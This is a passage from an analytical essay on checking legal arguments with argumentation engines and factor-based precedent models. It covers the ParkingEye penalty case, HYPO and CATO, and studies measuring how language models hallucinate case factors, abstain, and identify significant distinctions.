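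The undercut does not depend on this ranking. ParkingEye's opponent could still attack the exception's premises, for example by arguing that £85 was out of proportion. Preferences would normally affect whether that attack succeeds, as Modgil and Prakken note in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018).

An attack on a premise would have been less reliable. Estates Gazette's *ParkingEye Ltd v Beavis* reports a point from the Court of Appeal that ParkingEye could lose money indirectly, because the landowner would probably end its contract if it failed to manage the car park as required. This undermines p2, the premise that the charge exceeds any loss. But p2 also attacks the new argument, so without a preference between them, both stay out of the grounded extension. The memo's conclusion depends on p2, so it stays out too, but only until someone adds ParkingEye's later concession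 that the £85 was not a pre-estimate. Once *no pre-estimate* is a premise, the memo no longer needs p2, and only the exception can defeat its argument.

#### Where the exception comes from

A person, not the engine, found the exception by reading the judgment and recognising that one sentence limited the old rule, and then wrote r4. Without r4 in the store, the second run would have given the same answer as the first, however much computation the engine used. The memo couldn't have revealed the exception because it never mentions the shops, their customers or the cost of running the scheme. The missing defeater has to come from another source, such as a lawyer, a database, or a set of critical questions that prompts someone to look for exceptions.

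The facts also have to come from outside the engine, and *in proportion* is hardly a plain fact. The judges compared the £85 with local authority penalties, which could be up to £70 outside London and up to £130 within it. They noted that the trade association expected members to justify any charge above £100 in advance. They also gave weight to the size of the signs and to the many drivers who used the car park knowing of the charge. Mr Beavis offered no other evidence that the sum was excessive. A translator can put some of this into rules, such as *similar to local authority charges ⇒ in proportion*, which at least gives an opponent something specific to attack, but the engine cannot determine whether the charges are similar enough for the rule to apply.

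The repaired store is still incomplete. The second run shows only that the memo failed to establish a penalty. To conclude that Mr Beavis must pay, the engine also needs ParkingEye's argument that a party who breaks a contract owes the sum agreed for the breach unless the clause is unenforceable. Once someone adds this rule, the memo's argument attacks ParkingEye's, but the exception defeats the memo's argument and so reinstates ParkingEye's. The engine then accepts that Mr Beavis must pay.

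That happens to be the right answer, but the engine reaches it without testing the defence that persuaded Lord Toulson. Under the consumer regulations of 1999, an unfair term did not bind a consumer even if it was not a penalty. Lord Toulson thought ParkingEye had to show that a consumer would have agreed to the charge in individual negotiations, and that it had not done so. The majority thought a reasonable motorist would have agreed, in return for two hours of free parking. A memo for ParkingEye that covered only the penalty rule would omit a serious counterargument, and an engine whose store contained only that rule would not detect the omission.

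### Third run: an English test and an American one

Suppose the memo's writer learns of the exception and replaces the central step with two sentences: "A charge is a penalty if it is excessive. The £85 is excessive because ParkingEye lost nothing."

Each sentence resembles a real legal test, but the tests come from different countries. English courts ask whether the sum is excessive compared with the innocent party's legitimate interest. Many American courts follow section 356 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of contract law. It allows the parties to fix damages in advance only at an amount that is reasonable in light of the "anticipated or actual loss" and the difficulty of proving that loss. An unreasonably large sum is unenforceable as a penalty.

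The tests also differ in timing. An English court judges the clause as it stood when the parties agreed to it, so ParkingEye's actual loss from Mr Beavis's overstay is irrelevant. Under section 356, a court can consider actual loss. The memo's first sentence gives the English consequence of an excessive charge, but its second measures the excess by an American standard.

#### One symbol for two tests

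A translator who follows the memo's wording will probably use one symbol, *excessive*, in both places:

- s1: *exceeds loss ⇒ excessive*
- s2: *payable on breach, excessive ⇒ penalty*

The engine can now derive *excessive* from p2, *penalty* from *excessive*, and *unenforceable* from *penalty* by r3. The exception from the second run is still in the store, but it blocks r2, which the new argument does not use. Nothing attacks the new argument, so the engine accepts that the charge is unenforceable. It also accepts that the charge is in proportion, and it reports no problem.

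A more careful translator would record that a sum cannot be both *excessive* and *in proportion*. The premise *in proportion* and the argument for *excessive* then attack each other, so the grounded extension contains neither. Without *in proportion*, the exception is no longer established, and the engine cannot determine whether r2 applies. The case looks close only because one word has two meanings. The trial judge, the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court majority all rejected the penalty argument.

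#### Separate symbols

The third run uses separate symbols for the two tests:

- e1: *payable on breach, excessive for interest ⇒ penalty*
- u1: *exceeds loss ⇒ excessive for loss*
- u2: *payable on breach, excessive for loss ⇒ US penalty*

The American rules are simplified and leave out the difficulty of proving loss. The engine can still derive *excessive for loss* from p2, and then *US penalty*. But e1 requires *excessive for interest*, which no rule derives from the absence of loss, so the engine can no longer connect the memo's two sentences.

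The grounded extension now contains the six arguments from the second run and the two American ones, but not *penalty* or *unenforceable*. The accepted *US penalty* is harmless here because r3 applies only to English penalties. A better store would add a condition that American law governs the contract, so that the engine would not derive *US penalty* at all.

The same separation changes how the check classifies the original memo. So far, rule r2 has supported the memo's central step, and the fault was a missing defeater. If the translator decides that the 2015 judgment replaced r2 with e1, the store has no rule from *no pre-estimate* to *penalty*, and the same step becomes an unsupported inference. The judgment offers support for both keeping and removing r2. Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption expected the old tests to remain adequate for straightforward damages clauses, but they also wrote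 that the real question is whether a clause is penal, "not whether it is a pre-estimate of loss". The check rejects the memo either way, but the translator's choice changes the explanation the lawyer receives and what the lawyer needs to repair.

Someone had to notice that *excessive* meant two things, which took legal knowledge that the engine does not have. Noticing this was enough to find the error, and the third run mainly confirms its effect on the conclusion. If the translator misses the difference, a reviewer who compares the translation with the memo line by line may miss it too, because both use the same word. Researchers have measured how often translations of legal text go wrong, but a mistake like this is hard to count unless the person marking the translation knows both doctrines.

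A store that recorded the origin of each rule could help a little. In the shared-symbol version, s1 comes from an American source and s2 from an English judgment, so a program could warn that the argument combines rules from two legal systems without understanding either rule. The origin would have to include a date, because rules are redrafted. The Court of Appeals of Washington (1989) explained that section 356 came from a 1979 redraft of section 339 of the first Restatement of 1932, which Washington courts had relied on. Such warnings would sometimes be wrong, since courts borrow from other legal systems. Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption quoted an Australian definition of a penalty with some approval, then declined to follow a later Australian decision that extended the rule to payments not triggered by a breach. A warning based on origin would not help with the manslaughter memo, because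 both burdens of proof belong to the same legal system.

### A step that no rule supports

The memo's writer might add a second reason: "In any case, the charge was intended to deter drivers from overstaying, which makes it a penalty." The parties told the court in an agreed statement that deterrence was the charge's main purpose, but it does not follow that the charge was a penalty. Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption wrote that a deterrent is one kind of provision designed to influence conduct, and is not inherently penal.

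To catch this error, the checker has to keep the memo's steps separate from the rules in the store. If the translator enters *deterrent ⇒ penalty* as a rule, the engine will apply it like any other. The translator should instead enter *deterrent* as a premise and record "deterrent, therefore penalty" as a step to be tested. No rule in the store has *deterrent* as a condition, so the engine cannot take the step, and the checker can report that no rule connects a deterrent purpose with a penalty.

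The checker must also test each step separately, using only the reasons the memo gives for it. Suppose the store contains r2 but not yet the exception. If the checker tests whether *penalty* follows from everything in the memo, the engine can derive it through *no pre-estimate*, and the checker misses the faulty step about deterrence. The checker detects the gap when it supplies only *deterrent* and *payable on breach* as premises, because the engine cannot derive *penalty* from those alone.

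The warning is correct only because the store is up to date. In a 1996 case about interest on a bank loan, Mr Justice Colman held that a clause increasing the sum due after a default could be valid if it was commercially justifiable and "its dominant purpose was not to deter". A person compiling a store from that case might well include the rule *mainly deterrent ⇒ penalty*. The memo would then pass, and the engine's output would not show that the rule was out of date.

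### A false alarm

This kind of check also finds gaps that do not matter. The memo's first sentence treats the overstay as a breach, and the translation accepted this by entering *payable on breach* as a premise. A stricter translator would make the engine derive the breach from the stored rule *contract, broke a term ⇒ breach of contract*. The engine could not derive it, because the memo contains no statement that there was a contract, and the checker would flag the first sentence as an unsupported inference.

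The check correctly finds that the memo omits the premise that Mr Beavis had a contract with ParkingEye, but the omission does no harm, and few lawyers would want it flagged. Both sides accepted in the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court that he made the contract when he drove past the signs and parked. With an even stricter translation, the check would also flag the absence of a premise that two hours and 56 minutes is longer than two hours.

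The usual remedy is to let the engine assume such things until someone disputes them. If it assumes the contract by default, the breach follows and the engine no longer reports a gap. But it is not always clear in advance which assumptions are safe. The parties did not dispute that the £85 was payable for breach of a contract. Yet Lord Justice Moore-Bick, in the Court of Appeal, was inclined to doubt it, and Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption wrote that at one stage they had doubted it too. They considered whether the £85 might be a price for parking longer, which would have put it outside the penalty rule, and rejected the idea because the driver received no fixed period of extra time in return.

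Whoever sets up the checker has to decide how much to assume. If it assumes little, a lawyer gets a long list of objections to a short memo and may stop reading before reaching the one about legitimate interest. Adding assumptions shortens the list but makes the checker less useful, because it no longer tests the steps it assumes. Before November 2015, a lawyer could reasonably have treated as a safe assumption the rule that a sum which is not a genuine pre-estimate of loss is a penalty.

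## Checking model-written arguments from precedent against case facts

The argument in the parking memo relied on rules, and someone had to write out each rule before an engine could test it. For arguments from precedent in US trade secret law, researchers did much of this preparation decades ago by drawing up a standard list of 26 factors. Once a person has recorded a case as a set of these factors, a checker can compare an argument's statements about the case with that set.

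Kevin Ashley, who developed HYPO, now works on prompting language models to argue as HYPO did. In *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation* (2026), Ashley calls hand-built models of legal knowledge "passé" but thinks their argument schemes may still be useful. In *argument-scheme-based prompting*, the prompt sets out a scheme as a template, and the model fills it in with the facts of particular cases. A language model can invent factors, so its arguments need a check that HYPO's did not, because HYPO took its factors from the case records.

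### The three-step argument

HYPO's arguments have three steps, called *plies*. The plaintiff cites a precedent that a plaintiff won and points out the factors it shares with the current case. The defendant distinguishes that precedent and cites as a counterexample a precedent that a defendant won. The plaintiff then distinguishes the counterexample.

Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, give these three cases as an example:

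| Case | Winner | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current case | Undecided | Defendant agreed not to disclose | Agreement was not specific; plaintiff waived confidentiality |
| Precedent 1 | Plaintiff | Defendant agreed not to disclose; defendant bribed an employee | Information could be reverse-engineered |
| Precedent 2 | Defendant | Defendant bribed an employee; plaintiff restricted disclosures to outsiders | Agreement was not specific |

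The argument could run as follows:

1. The plaintiff cites Precedent 1. In both cases the defendant agreed not to disclose the information, and the plaintiff won the earlier one.
2. The defendant replies that Precedent 1 also involved a bribe, which the current case does not. The current case also has a vague agreement and a waiver, and Precedent 1 had neither. The defendant then cites Precedent 2, where the agreement was vague too and the defendant won.
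3. The plaintiff answers that the defendant in Precedent 2 had not agreed to keep the information secret, at least according to its list of factors, whereas this defendant had.

Some differences between a precedent and the current case are not grounds for distinguishing the precedent. Precedent 2 involved a bribe and restricted disclosures, and the current case involves neither. But those factors favored the plaintiff in Precedent 2, who still lost, so pointing out their absence would hurt the current plaintiff.

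In an argumentation framework, the two analogies rebut each other, and each distinction undercuts the analogy it targets. If every distinction counts, nothing attacks the distinctions and both analogies fail. The grounded extension then contains only the two distinctions, so the three steps don't determine who should win.

### Comparing the argument with the record

In an earlier pilot, Gray, Zhang and Ashley (2025) prompted language models to write three-step arguments and had people evaluate them. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the models could produce coherently structured arguments but sometimes introduced factors that were not in the cases. They could also fail to follow instructions, especially an instruction not to argue when the cases gave no basis for comparison. Human evaluation is slow, so the group then automated the check.

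The automated check starts with a program that generates *triples*, each made up of a current case and two precedents. The model under test writes a three-step argument from each triple. Another language model, GPT-4.1, then lists the factors cited for each case in the argument, and a program compares these lists with the original records.

For each case *c*, let R(*c*) be the set of factors in the record and E(*c*) the set that GPT-4.1 extracts from the argument. Three totals, each summed over the three cases, are enough for the first two scores:

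- N is the number of factors in the records, Σ |R(*c*)|.
- H is the number of hallucinated factors, Σ |E(*c*) \ R(*c*)|, which the argument attributes to a case that lacks them.
- U is the number of factors the argument attributes correctly, Σ |E(*c*) ∩ R(*c*)|.

The scores are:

- Hallucination accuracy = (1 − H/N) × 100%
- Factor utilisation = (U/N) × 100%
- Abstention ratio = (correct refusals / triples that call for a refusal) × 100%

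The three-step argument uses six of the nine factors in the example records above: three from the current case, two from Precedent 1 and one from Precedent 2. It makes no false attributions, so it scores 100% for hallucination accuracy and 67% for utilisation. If a model added that this defendant had bribed an employee, H would be 1 and hallucination accuracy would fall to 89%.

The example also shows that 100% utilisation is not always a sensible target. To reach it, the argument would have to mention the three remaining factors, none of which the scheme requires. A rebuttal that wrongly presented the bribe in Precedent 2 as a point in the plaintiff's favour would raise the score, because the bribe is in the record and the formula does not measure how the argument uses it.

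Hallucination accuracy has a similar gap, because it counts false statements that a factor is present but not false statements that one is absent. Suppose the defendant distinguishes Precedent 1 by falsely writing that there was no promise of secrecy in the current case. This would be a serious misstatement in a brief, but H stays at zero because the argument only denies a factor. The gap matters for two of the three steps, since distinguishing a precedent often means asserting that something is missing.

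### Eight models on 90 triples

Zhang and colleagues ran three tests with 30 triples each. In the first, the precedents shared factors with the current case and appeared in the expected order. The second reversed the order, so a model had to check the outcomes to see which precedent helped which side. In the third, neither precedent shared any factor with the current case. The prompt instructed the models to state in that situation that there was no common factor and then stop.

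The table gives the results for the first and third tests, in percent.

| Model | Hallucination accuracy, first test | Factor utilisation, first test | Hallucination accuracy, third test | Abstention ratio, third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.64 | 85.22 | 99.16 | 86.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.95 | 42.47 | 88.42 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-70B | 96.36 | 77.51 | 91.55 | 3.33 |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.39 | 64.63 | 84.91 | 0.00 |
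| Llama-4-Maverick | 96.96 | 53.95 | 94.35 | 50.00 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 96.45 | 69.47 | 86.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 91.38 | 72.61 | 88.94 | 23.33 |
| Qwen-QwQ-32B | 91.73 | 61.40 | 90.08 | 56.67 |

Hallucination accuracy was above 90% for every model in both tests where an argument was possible. This score can understate how often a model's attributions are false, because the formula divides by the number of factors in the record, not the number the model cited, and a model that cites few factors has few chances to be wrong. On the second test, Qwen-QwQ-32B scored 90.83% for accuracy and 52.51% for utilisation. For every 100 factors in the records, it attributed about 53 correctly and 9 falsely, so roughly 15% of its attributions were false. The same calculation for GPT-4o on the first test gives less than 0.5%.

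Utilisation varied much more, from about 42% for GPT-4o-mini to 85% for GPT-4o. Some of the omissions were harmless, but others would matter to a lawyer. In one argument, Llama-3-8B did not mention that the defendant had brought tools in both the current case and the plaintiff's precedent, a shared factor that favours the plaintiff. Its rebuttal also left out a difference that would have helped the plaintiff distinguish the defendant's precedent. An omitted distinction is a missing defeater, since it would undercut the other side's analogy. The utilisation score counts these omissions together with the harmless ones, although a program with the same records could list them separately.

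The models did worst at declining to argue. In the 30 triples with no shared factor, GPT-4o refused most often, in 26, followed by Qwen-QwQ-32B in 17, while three models never refused.

All eight models were available in May 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the rates are a poor guide to what a current model would do with the same prompt.

### True facts with no precedent behind them

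On one of the few occasions when GPT-4o failed to abstain, it wrote that the current case involved invasive techniques and deception, and that these supported the plaintiff. Both factors were in the record and do favour the plaintiff, so the argument scored perfectly on the hallucination measure.

The scheme for argument from precedent allows an inference from a precedent to the current case only if the two share a factor. In ASPIC+, one could write it as a defeasible rule: *current case has f, precedent has f, plaintiff won precedent ⇒ plaintiff should win*. If the cases share no factor, nothing can take the place of *f*, so the engine cannot build the argument and the inference is unsupported. The plaintiff may still have a good case on the facts alone, but the precedent does not strengthen it.

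In other failed abstentions, the arguments were false as well as unsupported. DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if there were no common factors, then argued that both the current case and the precedent involved security measures and a defendant who knew the information was confidential. Zhang and colleagues remark at one point that the failed abstentions contained no misattributed factors, but this example and their own scores contradict that. The three models that never abstained had hallucination accuracies of 84.91% to 88.42% on this test, which is around four or five false attributions per argument, given about 36 factors in a triple.

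Once cases are coded as lists of factors, a program can compare the lists without a language model and correctly reject all 30 triples. The abstention test shows how models behave when nobody checks them, but a lawyer who already had the coded records would do better to run the comparison first and ask a model for an argument only if the cases shared a factor.

### Adding a second model as a checker

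In *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, the same group (Zhang and Ashley, 2025) tried giving the check to another language model and added two roles. A "factor analyst" compares each step of the argument with the records and can order the writer to stop. An "argument polisher" then suggests improvements, and the writer may revise once. Zhang and Ashley tested four of the earlier models, with 90 triples for each of three scenarios and about five factors per case.

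When no factor was shared, the models abstained more often with the analyst. The abstention ratio rose from 5.56% to 87.78% for Llama-4-Maverick, from 0% to 42.22% for Llama-4-Scout, and from 0% to only 13.33% for GPT-4o. On the triples where an argument was possible, average utilisation was between 88.58% and 96.51%, so the analyst cannot have stopped many of those arguments.

Zhang and Ashley also tested a debate between a plaintiff model and a defendant model, without an analyst. Debate alone hardly helped, and every model's abstention rate was 6.67% or lower. An opponent has its own argument to write, and the scheme includes no instruction to object that the other side's precedent is irrelevant.

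In one example, GPT-4o-mini, prompted to be careful but working alone and arguing for a defendant, claimed that the current case and the precedent shared two factors: disclosure of the secrets to outsiders and disclosure in a public forum. The current case had neither. In the version with the analyst, the process stopped with an explanation that the two cases had no factors in common.

GPT-4o on its own never abstained here, although it abstained in 86.67% of such triples in the first study. This is odd because the cases were smaller, which should have made it easier to see that they shared no factor. The prompt is a more likely cause than case size. In the first study, the opening instruction, marked as important, was to stop if there was no common factor. The basic prompt in the second study only asked the model to say so if it could not make a valid argument for a step. An output counted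 as an abstention when it was "TERMINATE", a word that does not appear in that prompt as printed. Some of the zeros may therefore reflect the wording of the instructions more than the models' ability to recognise a bad analogy.

Another flaw in the prompt is that the sample answer credits the sample current case, which has three factors, with two more. The sample rebuttal then correctly states that one of these is missing. A model that closely imitated the sample would learn to make the mistake the study measures.

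The second study also included "mismatched" triples, in which each side was assigned a precedent that the other side had won. The analyst did well on these, with abstention ratios of 73.33% to 92.22%, perhaps because it only had to read the outcome and not compare two lists. It is less clear that abstaining was right, because it is correct only if each side must keep to its assigned precedent. In the printed example, the defendant could otherwise have used the plaintiff's assigned precedent, in which the defendant won despite having agreed not to disclose. The sample answer in the first study contains a counterexample of this type, where the defendant wins although all the shared factors favour the plaintiff.

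*Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (2026) applies the three-step form beyond trade secrets, to legal questions with a yes-or-no answer. Two models argue opposite sides, the plaintiff's model replies, and a third model acts as judge. The judge is prompted to answer the question independently first, then to identify weak or irrelevant points in the arguments and treat them as "supplemental reasoning, not as new facts". This setup doesn't need coded cases, but without them it lacks the record that made an objective comparison possible.

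### Invented cases and coded facts

Both of the Pittsburgh group's studies use synthetic cases, some of which could hardly occur in practice. In the first study, each case typically had 11 to 13 of the 26 factors. Suppose all three cases in a triple have 12, and the current case shares none with either precedent. Each precedent's 12 factors must then come from the 14 that the current case lacks, so the two precedents share at least ten factors, even though the plaintiff won one and the defendant won the other.

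The random outcomes also make some of the "non-arguable" triples arguable. In the printed example, the current plaintiff took security measures, the defendant used invasive techniques, and no factor favours the defendant. In one precedent, the plaintiff won even though both recorded factors favoured the defendant. A lawyer could argue, without any shared factor, that the current plaintiff has a stronger case than that one and so should also win. Abstaining was the right response to the prompt, but a checker that always required a shared factor would reject some good arguments.

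Using GPT-4.1 to extract the factors adds another source of error. Zhang and colleagues report that spot checks showed high accuracy, but they give no error rate. Extraction is fairly easy here because the arguments usually cite factors by number and name, so the model mainly has to match each factor to its case. An ordinary brief would be harder because it might describe a promise of secrecy over several paragraphs without using the label. A newer model's judgement may not be an adequate substitute for a person's either. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* tested GPT-5.4 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights and found its legal reasoning far from ideal. The human evaluators were stricter than the models that graded the same answers.

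The largest simplification is that the facts are already coded. Someone has to draw up the list of factors, then read each opinion and decide which are present. Models can help with the list, but in *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (Gray, Savelka and colleagues, 2024), the factors a model drew from court opinions with a little human help predicted outcomes less well than those defined by experts.

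The person coding a case can also conflate distinct legal concepts. The 26 factors distinguish a defendant who agreed not to disclose information from one who merely knew it was confidential. If the coder records knowledge as agreement, the check will accept arguments that repeat the mistake and flag correct descriptions of the case as hallucinations.

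## Testing which differences between cases matter

Judging whether one case is a good precedent for another takes more than a correct list of the factors in each. No two disputes have identical facts, so if every difference counted, almost every analogy would fail. CATO, the program that taught law students to compare cases, therefore distinguished between differences that leave a gap in the argument from precedent and differences that the side citing the precedent can explain away. It did this using a hierarchy of legal concepts above the factors.

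### From factors to legal issues

In *HYPO'S legacy*, Bench-Capon (2017) explains that CATO had a separate hierarchy for each of five legal issues, such as whether the defendant obtained the information by improper means. The 26 factors are at the bottom, and more abstract concepts, which later work calls *concerns*, sit between the factors and the issues. For example, the plaintiff revealing its information in a public forum counts against the concern that it made efforts to maintain secrecy. That concern bears on the issue of whether the information was a trade secret.

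Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, turned CATO's method into exact rules and tested whether language models could follow them. Every link in their hierarchy is either strong or weak, and a path from a factor up to a concern or issue is strong only if all its links are strong. "Support" can be for or against a concern, depending on which side the factor favours. The rules are:

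- A factor is a *distinction* if it favoured the winner of the precedent and is absent from the current case, or if it favours the side that lost the precedent and is present only in the current case.
- An opposing factor in the same case *blocks* a factor's support for a concern if the factor's path to the concern is weak and the opposing factor's path is strong.
- A factor gives *effective support* to a concern if its path is strong, or if its path is weak and nothing blocks it.
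- A lawyer can *emphasise* a distinction if it effectively supports a concern or issue that no factor for the same side effectively supports in the other case.
- A lawyer can *downplay* a distinction if it effectively supports a concern or issue that a different factor for the same side effectively supports in the other case.
- A distinction is *significant* if a lawyer can emphasise it and cannot downplay it.

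Suppose a plaintiff who took no security measures cites a precedent won by a plaintiff who had taken them but had also signed a waiver of confidentiality. The cases have two distinctions, the security measures in the precedent and the lack of any in the current case. To downplay the lack of security measures, the current plaintiff could reply that the earlier one had been careless too, because of the waiver. But the waiver is only weakly linked to the concern about secrecy, while security measures are strongly linked to it. The security measures therefore block the waiver, so the reply fails and both distinctions are significant.

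The last three rules are simpler than they look. Let S be the set of concerns and issues that a distinction effectively supports, and T the set that factors for the same side effectively support in the other case.

- A lawyer can emphasise the distinction if S \ T is not empty.
- A lawyer can downplay it if S ∩ T is not empty.
- It is significant if S is not empty and S ∩ T is.

One shared concern or issue anywhere in the hierarchy is therefore enough to make a distinction insignificant.

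These rules add a way to answer a distinction, which the three-step arguments about precedent lacked. Downplaying a distinction attacks it and so reinstates the analogy. A significant distinction cannot be downplayed, so the analogy fails unless some other argument attacks the distinction. A program with the coded cases and the hierarchy can therefore warn a lawyer about only the omitted distinctions that matter.

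### Six models and a solver

Zhang and colleagues generated pairs of cases with four factors each and used a program, which they call a solver, to compute the right answers from the rules. Each of the three tasks had 253 test instances. In the first task, a model had to list every distinction between two cases. In the second, it also received the hierarchy as text and had to analyse the role of one distinction. In the third, it had to find all the significant distinctions. The prompts contained the definitions, a step-by-step procedure and an example. An answer to the first or third task was correct only if it matched the solver's list exactly.

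Every model scored 100% on the first task. The table gives the results for the other two, in percent.

| Model | Role of one distinction | All significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.09 | 23.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.77 | 21.74 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 78.66 | 33.99 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.08 | 22.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.82 | 11.46 |
| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking version | 30.04 | 0.00 |

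All six models date from 2025, and there appears to be no published rerun on newer ones.

The exact-match rule makes the last column hard to interpret. A model that finds three of four significant distinctions scores the same as one that finds none. Leaving out a distinction also counts the same as adding a false one. A lawyer would usually worry more about the omission, because an opponent can answer a weak distinction but nobody can answer one that is missing from the memo.

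Strict scoring does not explain all of GPT-5's drop. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions. If GPT-5 judged each one correctly 92.09% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all eight right in about 52% of pairs, more than twice its actual score. By the same calculation, the thinking version of Qwen3 would get everything right in 38% of pairs with four distinctions and 15% of pairs with eight, so errors on single distinctions could account for its score of 33.99%.

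Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of combining several reasoning steps. They may be right, but the generator tailored its cases to each task, so the pairs in the third task may have been harder. The instructions may also have differed from the solver's rules. In the published walk-through, the distinction is a factor in the current case, and the check for downplaying looks for an alternative factor in that same case, whereas the prompt tells the model to look in the other case. The second task also has a discrepancy. The paper describes scoring two answers, whether a lawyer can emphasise the distinction and whether a lawyer can downplay it, but the printed prompt asks only whether the distinction is significant. A score for each distinction in the third task would help show which explanation is correct.

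The paper's title refers to its finding that models generated more reasoning text before wrong answers than before right ones. GPT-5 generated 45% more on the second task. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did the opposite on both harder tasks. Difficult pairs could also cause both the long reasoning and the errors. The result is not a reason to make models answer without reasoning, because the thinking version of Qwen3 did far better than the non-thinking version.

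### One missed link

Zhang and colleagues examined one pair from the third task in detail. The defendant had won the precedent. One distinction was factor F18 (the defendant's product was identical to the plaintiff's), which applied in the current case but not in the precedent.

The model gpt-oss-120b traced F18 to the issue of whether the defendant used the plaintiff's information, and then to the issue of improper means. It found no factor in the precedent that supported the plaintiff on use, so a lawyer could emphasise F18. It then concluded that nothing in the precedent supported the plaintiff on improper means either, which would make F18 significant.

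But the defendant in the precedent had used invasive techniques to get the information. This is factor F22, which strongly supports the issue of improper means by another path, the concern about questionable means. Both cases therefore have factors supporting the plaintiff on that issue, so under the rules a lawyer could downplay F18. The model had correctly found all four distinctions, but it missed this one link, which made its final list wrong.

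The thinking version of Qwen3 took much longer on the same pair of cases and got at least one similar step right. In the precedent, the plaintiff had disclosed its information in a public forum, which favoured the defendant. The model matched this with the current plaintiff's disclosure of information in negotiations, which also counts against efforts to maintain secrecy, and classified the public disclosure as not significant.

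The solver's answer on F18 depends on a debatable rule. According to Bench-Capon, CATO downplayed a distinction by finding a *sibling*, a factor with the same parent in the hierarchy. If the other case had only cousins, the distinction remained significant. F18 and F22 are cousins because they meet only at the issue of improper means, two links above each. By Bench-Capon's account, gpt-oss-120b was right to call F18 significant, even though it overlooked F22.

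There is a good legal reason to prefer the stricter rule. An identical product suggests that the defendant used the secret, whereas invasive techniques concern how the defendant got it. Evidence on one question does not replace evidence on the other, so a checker that treats them as interchangeable comes close to merging two legal tests.

### Keeping legal issues apart

The hierarchy can help prevent doctrinal conflation because it records which issue each fact bears on. The clearest version is in IBP, a program that came after CATO and predicts case outcomes. IBP arranges the issues according to an influential summary of American law. As Bench-Capon describes it, the plaintiff must show that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it. A trade secret must be valuable, and its owner must have tried to keep it secret. Misappropriation requires either improper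 means or use of the information in breach of a confidential relationship.

Suppose a memo argues that the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of confidence because the plaintiff kept its plans in a locked room. In IBP, security measures bear only on whether the plaintiff maintained secrecy, not on whether the parties had a confidential relationship. A checker can therefore flag the step as an unsupported inference and name the two issues the memo conflates, which is more helpful than only reporting that no rule fits.

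The check is weaker for the several factors that bear on two issues. For example, a nondisclosure agreement is evidence both that the plaintiff maintained secrecy and that there was a confidential relationship. If a memo treats these as a single requirement and cites the agreement for it, every step has a path, so the checker reports no error.

An argument may also cite a precedent for the wrong issue, for example by using a case that the plaintiff won on secrecy to argue about a confidential relationship. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) addresses this with a version of the argument from precedent that compares only the factors relevant to one issue and concludes only how to resolve that issue. This version requires someone to record which side won each issue in every precedent. That takes more work than recording who won the case, and some opinions may not make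 clear who won each issue.

The check can separate issues only if someone has already separated them. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021), in *Precedential Constraint*, distinguish precedents that divide a type of case into issues, precedents that settle conflicts between factors within an issue, and precedents that govern the step from facts to factors. The 2015 judgment on parking charges seems to belong to the first kind, because it changed the question a court has to ask. A checker whose hierarchy predated that judgment could have passed the faulty memo.

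The concerns in the middle of the hierarchy can themselves cause conflation, because they let different facts stand in for each other. Canavotto and Horty show both the value and the risk of this in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, with an example about two parents, Jo and Jack. Their daughter Emma folded her clothes but was inattentive in class. Jo reasoned that folding her clothes counted as tidying her room and therefore as behaving at home, and that this mattered more than misbehaving at school, so Jo let her have ice cream. Their son Max, who had made his bed but interrupted his teacher, then asked Jack for ice cream.

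The hierarchy makes Jo's decision binding on Jack, because Max also behaved at home and misbehaved at school. Without it, Jack knows only that folding clothes outweighed inattention, which does not settle a case about a made bed and an interruption. The hierarchy preserves Jo's reason only by treating folding clothes and making a bed as equivalent, which would be an error if a court thought they were different.

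In an objection that Canavotto and Horty quote, Bench-Capon argues that issues come from legislation, leading cases and authoritative commentaries, while concerns of this kind are an analyst's description of how judges have resolved the issues and are not part of the law. Canavotto and Horty accept that this may be true of trade secrets but defend intermediate concepts for reasoning about norms in general. For a checker of legal memos, Bench-Capon's point matters more, because a lawyer can look up the authority for a warning that a memo has merged two issues, but a warning based on a concern may have no authority behind it except the hierarchy.

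### Cases written as ordinary prose

All of this requires cases that somebody has already coded. Bench-Capon reports that IBP correctly predicted 91.8% of the outcomes in a test on 184 hand-coded trade secret cases. A companion program, SMILE, was meant to find the factors in the text of the cases, but it did rather worse. Language models process text much better than the software of that period, so researchers have returned to the problem.

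Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, looked for a way to code only the new case and leave the precedents as prose. They built on an earlier method that turns coded precedents into an argumentation framework. Each precedent is an argument for its outcome, and a default argument with no factors represents the result when nothing else is known. Attacks arise in two ways:

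- A precedent attacks one with the opposite outcome if it has all the same factors and at least one more, unless a less detailed precedent with its own outcome can make the attack instead. Precedents can attack the default argument in the same way.
- The new case attacks any precedent with a factor that the new case lacks, because that precedent is irrelevant to it.

The default outcome stands if the default argument is in the grounded extension. Otherwise the opposite outcome wins.

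In one example, a bank decides credit card applications, with rejection as the default. It rejected one applicant with a limited credit history. It approved another who had a limited credit history and insufficient income but a long and stable employment history. A new applicant has a limited credit history and a positive relationship with the bank. The approval attacks the default argument and the earlier rejection. But the new case attacks the approval, because the approval involved income and employment factors that the new case lacks. The default argument is therefore in the grounded extension, so the method rejects the application.

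In the new version, a language model reads the description of each precedent and checks whether the new applicant's factors cover it. If they do, the model identifies which of those factors are in the description. A program then builds the framework from the results. People do not have to code the precedents or reveal them to whoever is handling the new case.

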